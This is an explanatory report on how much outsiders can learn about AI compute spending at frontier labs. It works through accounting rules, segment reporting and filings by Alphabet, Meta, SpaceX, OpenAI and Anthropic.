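# What can still be known about spending on computing power by leading AI labs inside large technology companies

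## What does "spending on AI compute" mean, and who does the spending?

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips, which developers can buy or rent. Technology companies install hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres. Frontier labs, the organisations that build the most capable models, spend billions of dollars a year on compute. Researchers use the size of this spending to explain and forecast progress in AI. Some laws impose duties only for models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold.

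How much outsiders can learn about the spending depends heavily on who owns the lab. In the United States, a company with publicly traded shares must publish audited accounts, but a private company generally doesn't have to. A lab inside a larger company has no published accounts of its own, so the public can lose information when a large company absorbs a lab. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs fit that pattern. xAI fits it less well, because it published little as a private company and SpaceX disclosed more in its stock-market filings after buying it.

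### Five labs and their owners

The five labs with the most compute in 2025 and 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on the industry.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a separate company and is still private. Its chief executive thought this an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also separate, but its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Neither controls it, because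 the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors.

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023. Meta Superintelligence Labs is a unit of Meta, the owner of Facebook, and is led by Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta in June 2025. Fewer than 200 people make up the core group that builds its models, and they rely on engineers and infrastructure across the rest of Meta, according to Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026), which draws on a report in Fortune. Meta plans $130 billion to $145 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. That total does not separate what the core group uses from what the advertising business uses.

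SpaceXAI began in 2023 as Elon Musk's company xAI. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite business, bought it in February 2026 and went public that June. SpaceXAI's ownership may change again. Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger* reports that both companies have appointed committees of directors to negotiate a merger.

The labs also differ in how they get their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent capacity from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips owned by their parent companies, which keep much of the capacity for other purposes. Google also rents some of its chips to Anthropic, a competitor of Google DeepMind.

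### Four quantities under one name

A report on "AI compute spending" may be about the chips a company owns, the capacity a lab can use, the cost in a given year, or the computation that went into one model. These can differ widely, as the OpenAI figures below show. The figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which combines OpenAI's disclosures with press reports and Epoch's own modelling.

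| Quantity | Usual unit | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Number of chips, or H100-equivalents, on a date | Very few |
| Capacity available | H100-equivalents or gigawatts, on a date | 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025; about 1.74 million H100-equivalents |
| Compute expense | Dollars in a period | About $16.3 billion of cloud rent in 2025 |
| FLOP for one model | Total arithmetic operations | No published figure for its flagship models |

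A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The compute used for a model is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The H100, the most widely used Nvidia chip in 2023 and 2024, is rated at 1,979 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that lets chips work fast.

Epoch AI uses that rating to add up chips of different makes. It divides each chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is rated about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, while each of Amazon's Trainium2 chips counts as about two thirds of one. The measure is based on specifications, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance.

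The capacity available to a lab is harder to determine than ownership, because someone has to decide which computing counts as the lab's. Epoch AI leaves out chips that a parent company rents to others. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, it also tries to leave out "core business" work such as recommending advertisements, though it concedes that the division is not clean. For labs that are separate companies, it is also unclear whether to count chips that run their models on another company's cloud. Anthropic pays for the chips Amazon uses to sell access to Claude on its cloud service, but OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent chips under its pre-2026 arrangement with Microsoft. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting and estimates that this choice changes its figures by around 10–25%.

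Companies often state capacity as electrical power. A gigawatt figure may cover only the computing equipment (IT power) or the whole facility with its cooling. In Epoch AI's model, the whole facility draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as the computing equipment. The computing power available per gigawatt also depends on the type of chip. On Epoch AI's figures for server power, one gigawatt of IT power can run about 690,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or about 480,000 of its later GB200 chips, which have the computing power of 1.2 million H100s. This is why OpenAI's power capacity could grow nine- to tenfold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025 while its estimated computing power grew about 17-fold.

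Because so many of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI gives each one a range, repeatedly draws random values from the ranges, and calculates the result each time. The middle result is its central estimate, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results. For Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, the central estimate is 1.58 million H100-equivalents and the interval is 1.01 million to 2.55 million. The interval ratio, which is the top divided by the bottom, is 2.5, compared with only 1.3 for SpaceXAI. Epoch AI admits to "some guesswork" in the ranges, so an interval reflects the modellers' uncertainty given their assumptions. The true figure could be outside the interval if an assumption about Google's internal use of chips is badly wrong.

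### One chip in three sets of accounts

The designer, owner and user of the same chip record different dollar amounts for it, in different years. Suppose that in October 2026 a chip designer sells a chip to a cloud company for $30,000. The chip also needs a server, a network and a building, and its share of these costs another $20,000. The machine starts work on 1 January 2027. The delay between sale and first use is called the deployment lag, which Epoch AI estimates at between half a quarter and two quarters for the chips that OpenAI uses.

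The cloud company's $50,000 is capital expenditure, which is money spent on an asset that will last for years. The company expects to use the machine for five years, so it deducts $10,000 a year from its profit as depreciation. It rents the machine to a lab for $2 an hour, or $17,520 for a full year. That price is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour for one H100-equivalent in 2024.

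| Step | Chip designer records | Cloud company records | Lab records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale, October 2026 | $30,000 of revenue | $30,000 of capital expenditure | Nothing |
| Installation, to December 2026 | Nothing | $20,000 of capital expenditure | Nothing |
| Use, each year from 2027 to 2031 | Nothing | $17,520 of revenue; $10,000 of depreciation, plus electricity and upkeep | $17,520 of compute expense |

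Some long rental contracts count as leases under accounting rules, so the renter also shows an asset and a debt on its balance sheet. The larger exception is labs inside bigger companies. If Google buys the machine and Google DeepMind uses it, Alphabet still records the purchase and the depreciation, but no company bills another, so the published accounts have no figure for the last column.

A company that buys 200,000 of these machines spends $10 billion, and they depreciate by $2 billion a year. If they all go into use on 1 July, the company records $1 billion of depreciation in that calendar year. The remaining $9 billion stays on the balance sheet and becomes an expense over the next four and a half years. If the machines are still unused at the end of December because their building isn't ready, the company records no depreciation on them that year. A company that is expanding fast will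 therefore report capital expenditure far above its compute expense. Epoch AI's database of AI companies covers yearly compute expense and excludes the upfront cost of data centres.

Suppose one lab rents all 200,000 machines from 1 July and has paid about $1.75 billion by the end of the year. Adding this to the owner's $10 billion gives $11.75 billion of "AI spending", but the owner bought only $10 billion of equipment, and it uses the rent to recover that cost, pay for electricity and make a profit. To avoid double counting, a total must include either the capital expenditure of all the owners or the compute expense of all the users, not a mix of the two.

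Adding SpaceX's purchases to Anthropic's cloud bills over several years would count some machines twice. SpaceX put $16.4 billion of capital expenditure into AI in the third quarter of 2026 and earned most of its $7.6 billion of AI revenue by renting out computing capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Counting future commitments can also overstate near-term spending. Anthropic has promised about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, but The Tech Portal put the part due within 12 months at $69.8 billion.

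### The compute behind one model

The FLOP total for a model is the number of chips, times their rated speed, times the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, times the number of seconds they run. If 10,000 H100s run for 100 days at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, they perform about 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chip's rated speed is half as high with 16-bit numbers, so the same run would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Either run would cost $48 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

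That is a small sum beside a yearly compute bill of $16.3 billion, mostly because the calculation covers only a final training run, the one that produces the released model. Research compute, often called R&D compute, also includes experiments, synthetic data (training text that other models generate) and models that the lab abandoned. Labs also use compute for inference, which means running a finished model for customers or for their own staff. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) sorts reported spending into research and inference, but the reports are not always detailed enough for this. Its example for OpenAI in 2022, a projection of $416 million, covers "computing and data" together.

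Labs used to publish training compute routinely. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, gave a figure of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company withheld the training compute, model size and hardware, citing competition and safety. Meta was still publishing training compute in 2024, when it gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Documentation is often incomplete even for models that anyone can download. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* looked for training hardware in the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, was among the developers that had not disclosed their use of Huawei's Ascend chips, although it had been widely reported.

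### What full disclosure would contain

A lab that disclosed its compute completely would publish these figures every year, whether it stood alone or belonged to a larger company:

- the chips that it owns or rents on a fixed date, by type, with the names of the owners
- for a lab inside a larger company, its allocation share, meaning the fraction of the parent's compute that it uses
- its power capacity, with a statement of whether this means IT power or the whole facility
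- its compute expense, with cloud rent, depreciation and running costs on separate lines
- capital expenditure on its behalf, the date when the equipment starts work, and commitments for later years
- the division of its compute between research and inference, and the part of research that went to final training runs
- the training FLOP of each released model, with the number format and the stages of training that the total covers
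- its treatment of chips on which cloud partners run its models for their own customers

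## Why do a lab's figures disappear when a large company owns it?

American accounting rules require a listed company to report on the whole company and on each part that its management runs as a separate business. A lab that is not one of those parts gets no figures of its own, even if it spends billions of dollars a year. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are both in this position. SpaceX runs its AI business as a separate part, so its accounts include figures for that business.

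### The accounting rules

A parent company publishes consolidated accounts, which treat the parent and its subsidiaries as a single business, so payments within the group cancel out. Suppose a subsidiary lab pays its parent $5 billion a year for computing. The lab records the $5 billion as an expense and the parent records it as revenue, but the consolidated accounts contain neither entry. The only computing costs they include are payments to outsiders, such as electricity suppliers, and depreciation on the group's machines. Alphabet eliminates internal transactions in this way, according to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025.

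A listed company must also disclose material facts. In US law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, which depends partly on the company's size. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing capacity. That is about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, which Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) puts at $18.7 billion, so SpaceX could hardly have left the contract out of its prospectus. The same sum is less than 4% of Alphabet's revenue. Materiality also depends only on what investors need to know. How a lab divides its compute between training and inference may matter a great deal to a forecaster or a regulator but very little to a shareholder.

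The rules on separate reporting are in Topic 280 of the US accounting code, usually called ASC 280. Under these rules, a part of a company is an operating segment if it meets three conditions:

- it carries on business activities that can earn revenue, including revenue from other parts of the company
- the company has separate financial information about it
- the company's "chief operating decision maker", usually the chief executive, regularly reviews its results in order to assign resources and judge its performance

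A company must report an operating segment separately if it reaches 10% of the segments' combined revenue, profit or loss, or assets. A headquarters or a department that earns no revenue of its own is not an operating segment. Whether a lab counts as a segment therefore depends on how executives choose to run the company, and the same lab could be a segment in one company and part of the overheads in another.

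At Alphabet the decision maker is the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He reviews the operating profit of Google Services (Search, YouTube, advertising, Android and consumer subscriptions), Google Cloud, and a group of smaller businesses called Other Bets, which includes the robotaxi company Waymo. Google DeepMind works for all three and is not a segment itself.

An amendment of November 2023 requires companies to list the significant expenses of each segment that the decision maker regularly sees. Alphabet first applied it in its 2024 accounts, according to its *FAQs and General Information*, and reports two cost lines for each of its two large segments. For Google Cloud in 2025, these were $22.1 billion of employee compensation and $22.7 billion of "other costs and expenses". The second line combines the cost of using data centres with advertising, legal matters and outside services, so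 it doesn't give a separate compute expense even for Cloud.

Similarly, a company has to publish capital expenditure by segment only if the decision maker receives it by segment. Alphabet does not use asset information to evaluate its segments, and its segment note does not include capital expenditure. SpaceX publishes capital expenditure for every segment.

### Alphabet-level activities

Alphabet reports the cost of developing Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, under "Alphabet-level activities", a line for costs it doesn't assign to any segment.

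| Year | Alphabet-level activities | Operating profit of the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $9.2 billion | $84.3 billion |
| 2024 | $10.5 billion | $112.4 billion |
| 2025 | $16.76 billion | $129.0 billion |

The line includes "certain AI-focused shared research and development activities", which cover staff pay and the use of data centres to develop general AI models. It also includes philanthropy, some finance, personnel and legal costs, certain fines and settlements, severance payments, the cost of giving up office space, and gains or losses on currency hedges. Alphabet's results for the fourth quarter of 2025, as reproduced by James Sharp, describe the line as primarily shared AI research and development. AI therefore makes up more than half of the total, but Alphabet gives no percentage.

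The $16.76 billion is an imperfect proxy for Google DeepMind's budget, though it is sometimes used as one. It includes the fines, donations and office costs, which make it too high, but leaves out the cost of inference. That cost falls under Google Services when a consumer uses Gemini in Search, and under Google Cloud when a business uses Gemini through the cloud. According to Epoch AI, the figure may also exclude some DeepMind research that is closely tied to a product.

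Even the AI part of the line doesn't separate computing from pay. The accounts are consistent with computing making up half of the whole line in 2025, or $8.4 billion, but also with a quarter, or $4.2 billion. The recorded computing expense also lags far behind purchases, because Alphabet generally depreciates servers over six years. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript* reports capital expenditure of $91.4 billion in 2025 and depreciation of $21.1 billion.

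Year-to-year changes in the line can also mislead. It rose by 82% from 2023 to 2025, but it included most of the charges for cutting staff and office space in 2023 and 2024, so spending on AI probably grew faster than the total. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the line reached $5.9 billion, up from $2.8 billion a year earlier, but that rise may overstate the growth in AI spending. The line includes philanthropy, and Alphabet's general and administrative expenses rose that quarter mainly because it had changed the timing of its charitable contributions. Epoch AI gives $5.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

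DeepMind isn't an operating segment, so Alphabet doesn't have to test whether it is large enough to need its own figures. One such test, the 10% test for profit and loss, compares a segment's loss with the combined profits of the profitable segments, which were $153.3 billion for Alphabet in 2025. If Alphabet-level activities, the line that includes DeepMind, had been the loss of a single operating segment, it would have reached the threshold in 2025, at 10.9%, but not in 2023 or 2024. DeepMind's part of the line may be below the threshold.

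DeepMind's original London company is one partial exception to the lack of accounts, because Britain requires private companies to file them every year. Those accounts cover only that company, while the division also includes researchers in the United States who came from Google Brain. A charge for computing in the London accounts would be a price that one Alphabet company set for another, and it would cover only part of the lab's work.

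### One fleet of chips with many users

Google DeepMind also has no clearly separate set of machines. Alphabet's finance chief said in the *Anat Ashkenazi Morgan Stanley Transcript* (2026) that the company adds up demand from its own businesses and from cloud customers, decides on a total for its purchases, and then distributes the capacity. Most of the company's internal work runs on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Google tries to keep them busy all day by "moving that capacity to where it's needed". A chip could answer Search queries in the afternoon and train a Gemini model at night. Neither the invoice for that chip nor Alphabet's total for capital expenditure shows that DeepMind used it.

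Alphabet measures the use of its data centres internally. It charges the cost to its segments "generally based on usage, headcount, or revenue", and it charges the development of general AI models to Alphabet-level activities. The choice of method can greatly change the result. For example, if a data centre costs $100 million a year, and a lab uses 40% of its computing hours but employs 5% of the company's staff, the lab would be charged $40 million based on usage but $5 million based on headcount. A published figure for DeepMind's compute expense would mean little without a description of the method.

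The most specific public statement about the fleet concerns Google Cloud's share. In February 2026 Ashkenazi told investors that Cloud would get just over half of Alphabet's machine-learning compute that year, and in March she said "approximately half or just over half". The evidence for 2025 is weaker because Epoch AI relies on a press report that Google expected to allocate around half of its capacity to Cloud, and the actual share may have differed. It is also unclear whether Alphabet measures the split in dollars, electrical power or computing speed.

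The split doesn't separate DeepMind from the rest of Alphabet either. Cloud's half includes capacity that outside customers rent and most of the computing that runs Gemini for businesses. The other half includes DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini, together with Search, YouTube, advertising and other internal work. To estimate the lab's share of capacity, an outsider therefore has to guess DeepMind's part of each half, and these guesses cause most of the uncertainty in the estimates.

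On the same February call, Ashkenazi listed frontier model development by Google DeepMind among the purposes of Alphabet's capital expenditure, along with Google Services, Cloud and Other Bets, but she gave no amount for any of the four. She did say that about 60% of the 2025 investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and 40% to data centres and networking equipment.

### Meta's statement about its core business

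Meta divides its accounts into two segments: Family of Apps, which includes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. Meta Superintelligence Labs is not a segment, and Meta has no line that groups together shared AI research, as Alphabet does with Alphabet-level activities. Outsiders have had to rely on occasional remarks by executives for information about the lab's spending.

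The most useful of these came in early 2025, when, according to Epoch AI, Meta forecast that most of its capital expenditure that year would go to its "core business" and less than half to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The forecast doesn't show what share of Meta's AI chips went to the lab, because the core business uses AI chips too. Meta chooses which posts and advertisements to show using large AI models, which it trains on thousands of chips.

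Meta's capital expenditure thus has three parts: generative AI, AI for the core business, and everything that isn't AI, such as ordinary servers and offices. The forecast put the last two together above half. Epoch AI works through what this allows. Suppose the core business took 51% of the total and generative AI took 49%. The split of the AI spending then depends on how much of the total was for AI at all:

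| Share of all capital expenditure that was for AI | AI for the core business, as a share of AI spending | Generative AI, as a share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51% | 49% |
| 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 60% | 18% | 82% |

Meta hasn't published the percentage in the first column. The forecast doesn't set a lower limit either, since a "majority" could mean 80% or 90%. It is consistent with almost any division of the AI chips, but it rules out frontier AI having displaced all of Meta's other data-centre investment.

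The forecast also predates the mid-2025 hiring campaign for Meta Superintelligence Labs, and plans may have changed with it. It covers only one year's purchases, so it leaves out chips from earlier years, which the lab can also use, and capacity that Meta rents from cloud companies. Meta disclosed $40 billion of cloud contracts signed in October 2025, but Epoch AI could not determine how much these overlap with the individual deals reported in the press.

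Meta's other statements about the lab are hard to turn into quantities. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but he gave neither the amount of compute nor the number of researchers. Meta gave more useful detail about a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it built in late 2024 and said would train frontier models. The cluster made up about 15% of Meta's AI compute at the time, so if no other team used it, the lab had at least that share. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that the recommendation teams shared the cluster, but isn't certain.

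### What SpaceX's listing revealed about xAI

Before the merger, xAI was private and had no duty to publish accounts. It did announce the number of chips at Colossus, its data-centre site near Memphis, and it was known to have trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. The public learned about its losses mostly through leaks to the press.

SpaceX was also private, so PitchBook (2026) had to piece together the company's finances from public disclosures, regulatory filings and outside data. In early 2026, it estimated SpaceX's 2025 revenue at nearly $16 billion. The prospectus gave a figure of $18.7 billion, but about $3 billion of that came from xAI and the social network X, which xAI had bought in 2025. PitchBook's estimate was therefore close for the rocket and satellite businesses.

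SpaceX published the prospectus on 20 May 2026, and its shares began trading on 12 June. The prospectus reported xAI and X together as a segment called AI. The segment's operating loss was $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026). SpaceX also disclosed that its two Colossus data centres provided about 1.0 gigawatt of computing power.

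Press accounts gave two very different figures for the unit's capital expenditure in 2025. TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* (2026) repeated a report of around $20 billion of AI-related spending, while *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) gave $12.7 billion for the AI segment. The segment figures from the prospectus settle the matter:

| Segment | Capital expenditure in 2024 | Capital expenditure in 2025 |
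|---|---|---|
| AI | $5.6 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Connectivity (Starlink satellite internet) | $3.5 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Space (rockets and launches) | $2.0 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Whole company | $11.2 billion | $20.7 billion |

The larger press figure is almost certainly the total for the whole company, including rockets and satellites. AI took 61% of it.

The word "burned" in the second article's title is also misleading, because the $6.4 billion is an operating loss. It includes depreciation, which uses no cash, and excludes the $12.7 billion of new equipment and buildings. The AI segment must have used much more than $6.4 billion in cash that year.

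SpaceX's explanation of why its costs changed contains some of the most useful details for outsiders. Depreciation on AI chips rose by $1.67 billion in 2025, and spending on "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by about $1.85 billion. SpaceX did not give the totals, and the second increase combines cloud rent with other costs, probably the running costs and other depreciation of its own data centres. Epoch AI used these increases to estimate how much xAI paid for rented computing.

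Epoch AI started with 2024, when the segment's entire research and development expense was $1.18 billion, so the research part of the cloud rent had to be lower than that. The cluster that trained Grok 2 would have cost about $350 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that cloud rent was running at $300 million to $1 billion a year at the end of 2024. It then added a plausible part of the 2025 increase, which gave $1 billion to $2 billion for 2025, with about $3 billion as a fairly strict maximum. The range is wide, but without the prospectus Epoch AI would have had little basis for an upper limit.

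SpaceX has reported on the segment every quarter since the listing. The figures below come from Morningstar for the first quarter, from Fortune (2026) and Barchart for the second, and from Financial Express (2026) and Hargreaves Lansdown (2026) for the third.

| Quarter of 2026 | Capital expenditure, whole company | Capital expenditure, AI segment | Operating result, AI segment |
|---|---|---|---|
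| First | $10.1 billion | $7.7 billion | Loss of $2.5 billion |
| Second | $18.4 billion | $15.8 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion |
| Third | $19.6 billion | $16.4 billion | Profit |

SpaceX's computing capacity rose from 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March to 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September. It spent $32.2 billion on the segment in those six months, or about $46 billion for each gigawatt added. Hargreaves Lansdown puts the usual cost of a gigawatt at $30 billion to $50 billion, so SpaceX's spending and capacity figures are broadly consistent. The comparison is rough because some of the money will have paid for equipment that came into use later, and some of the added capacity came from equipment bought earlier.

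Neither Alphabet nor Meta publishes anything comparable for its lab. The segment's 2025 capital expenditure is also a reasonable approximation of the cost of xAI's own expansion, because Epoch AI assumes that xAI used all of Colossus until May 2026. The approximation is slightly too high because X needed some equipment of its own.

### What the SpaceX segment mixes together

The segment's figures became much less informative about the lab in May 2026, when SpaceX began renting out Colossus. The segment, which SpaceX has since renamed Super Intelligence, now contains at least four businesses: the lab and its chatbot Grok, the social network X, the coding assistant Cursor (which SpaceX bought in 2026), and the rental of computing capacity to other AI companies.

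The largest known rental contract is with Anthropic, which pays $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. It runs through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while capacity was being added, according to the prospectus passage quoted in *SpaceX S-1* (2026), a forum thread started by cachecow. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, starting in October 2026. Reflection AI, a start-up that develops AI models, has a contract for $150 million a month.

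These terms allow a rough division of the segment's third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion. Anthropic's full fee for three months is $3.75 billion, about half of the total. Reflection AI would add at most $450 million. The Khaleej Times (2026) also lists Google as a source of revenue, but according to Epoch AI, Google's contract began only after the quarter ended. Subtracting the Anthropic and Reflection AI fees leaves about $3.4 billion for Cursor, X, Grok and any other rentals. The quarterly figures don't separate Grok from the rest of that sum.

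The prospectus didn't separate it either. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* attributes much of the segment's revenue growth in 2025 to a category called "AI solutions and infrastructure". The category included $365 million from subscriptions, but that figure combines X and Grok, and people who pay for X may rarely or never use Grok. SpaceX also counted 117 million monthly users of Grok's features in March 2026, which gives some indication of Grok's popularity but not of its revenue.

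The segment's growth is no better a guide. Its third-quarter revenue was more than nine times as high as a year earlier, which Hargreaves Lansdown attributes to new cloud contracts and the purchase of Cursor. Google's contract alone will add $2.76 billion a quarter from October, even if Grok gains no customers. The move from loss to profit has the same problem, because rent from Anthropic can cover the lab's losses without any change in its research spending.

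Rental income is also a poor measure of the number of chips. Epoch AI presumes that Google's 110,000 chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which would make them equal to about 280,000 H100s. Google would then be paying about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024. Converting SpaceX's rental revenue into chips at the 2024 price would give more than double the true number.

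Figures for capital expenditure and capacity now also combine the lab's own computing power with what is rented to customers. The 1.7 gigawatts include the data centre that Anthropic occupies, and new machines may go to the lab or to a customer. Outsiders can subtract some of the rented capacity because the contracts are public, but they don't know how large Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 is. According to Hargreaves Lansdown, SpaceX prefers short-term contracts, so the division between the lab and its customers could change often.

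SpaceX's disclosures show its tenants' spending more clearly than its own lab's, because only the tenants' payments are public.

A merger with Tesla would complicate the figures further. On 20 October 2026 Elon Musk called the merger "a good idea" but left the decision to the two companies' committees and is taking no part in their discussions. Shareholders would also have to approve a deal. Financial Express reported that the bank Barclays thought the companies could announce one before Tesla's annual meeting in December.

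A merged company would still have to report the AI business separately if its chief executive continued to review it as a segment, because the business is large enough to pass the 10% test easily. But what the segment covers could change. Tesla trains its own software for cars and robots, and if the merged company did that work on the same machines as Grok, SpaceXAI would be in much the same position as Google DeepMind.

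### Ownership, segments and shared chips compared

Ownership by a large company doesn't by itself make a lab's figures disappear. Audited figures for xAI's losses and capital expenditure became public only after SpaceX bought it. The effect of a merger depends on what the lab would otherwise have disclosed. A private lab may disclose almost nothing, but a lab with publicly traded shares has to publish full accounts, and a merger could remove most of that information.

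Sharing chips doesn't prevent a company from reporting a division's finances either. Google Cloud and DeepMind use the same infrastructure, and Alphabet has to use internal rules to decide how much of the cost belongs to Cloud. It still published Cloud's 2025 revenue of $58.7 billion, costs of $44.8 billion and operating profit of $13.9 billion, because Cloud is a segment. Segment reporting is therefore the most important of the three for figures in dollars.

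Segment reporting helps less with physical quantities than with spending, because the rules don't require a company to publish chip counts, electrical power or FLOP. SpaceX reported on the same segment before and after it rented out Colossus 1, but its total capacity was a good guide to the lab's capacity only before the rental. Outsiders can know how much computing a lab can use only if the lab has its own fleet or the company states the lab's share.

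Companies can publish more than the rules require. Ashkenazi told investors how much of Alphabet's machine-learning compute would go to Cloud, though no accounting standard required it, and she could disclose Google DeepMind's share in the same way.

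## What do OpenAI and Anthropic disclose, and how reliable is it?

OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company, so outsiders don't have to estimate what share of a larger company's chips they use. Anthropic's accounts have been public since it filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and they include a figure for compute. OpenAI has not published accounts, so public information about its spending comes from its own announcements, testimony by its president, and press reports.

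### Evidence ranked by the penalty for error

| Kind of evidence | Penalty for a false figure |
|---|---|
| Audited accounts in a prospectus | Investors can sue the company without proving intent. Directors, underwriters and auditors may also be liable, and deliberate fraud is a crime. |
| Sworn testimony | Prosecution for perjury, but only if the witness knew that the statement was false |
| Company statements | Damage to reputation, and a possible fraud claim if the statement misled investors |
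| Leaked investor papers | The company may be liable to the investors it gave the papers to, but not to readers of a press report about them |
| Rivals' estimates | Almost none, and a rival may benefit from making a competitor look weak or extravagant |

Penalties discourage lying but don't make forecasts accurate, so a leaked figure for last year's spending may be closer to the truth than sworn testimony about next year's. In a prospectus, auditors must check the annual accounts but not the half-year and quarterly figures, although the company is liable to investors for both.

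Other companies' filings also disclose information about the labs, and false statements in them carry the same penalties as in a lab's own filings. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 filings by other companies that named Anthropic between January and mid-July 2026, when Anthropic had filed nothing publicly. Amazon's quarterly report, for example, recorded its $8.0 billion investment in Anthropic's convertible notes. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* noted that Anthropic's first contract for Colossus became public through SpaceX's prospectus. Such filings are reliable about a single contract or investment, but they can't establish a lab's total spending on computing power.

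### Anthropic's compute expense

Anthropic reports a total for "compute and infrastructure" that covers all its work, from training models to serving customers. It was $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In all of 2025 it was $7.33 billion, or 58% of the company's operating expenses. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) first reported that figure from a leaked draft, and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* confirmed it from the public version.

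An amendment of 2 November added figures for the third quarter of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts compute for that quarter at $10 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute expense for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a rise from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half of the year gives a slightly more precise third-quarter figure of $9.8 billion.

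In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $11.56 billion in revenue, or $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, so compute cost about $5.6 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that compute costs had risen 300% from the same quarter of 2025, so they were about $1.4 billion in that earlier quarter. Compute costs for the remaining quarters can then be calculated by subtraction.

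| Quarter | Anthropic's compute expense (calculated) |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.9 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $3.0 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.8 billion |

Part of the third-quarter jump came from short-term contracts. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of extra capacity at higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the purchase to the quarter's loss.

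It is not clear how much of the $5 billion Anthropic charged to that quarter. Total compute expense rose by only $4.3 billion from the second quarter. If the whole $5 billion fell in the third, spending on all other compute must have gone down, which seems unlikely because new long-term capacity was arriving. More likely, some of the $5 billion belongs to later quarters, or the second quarter also included short-term capacity. Compute wasn't the only cause of the loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) also mentions a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

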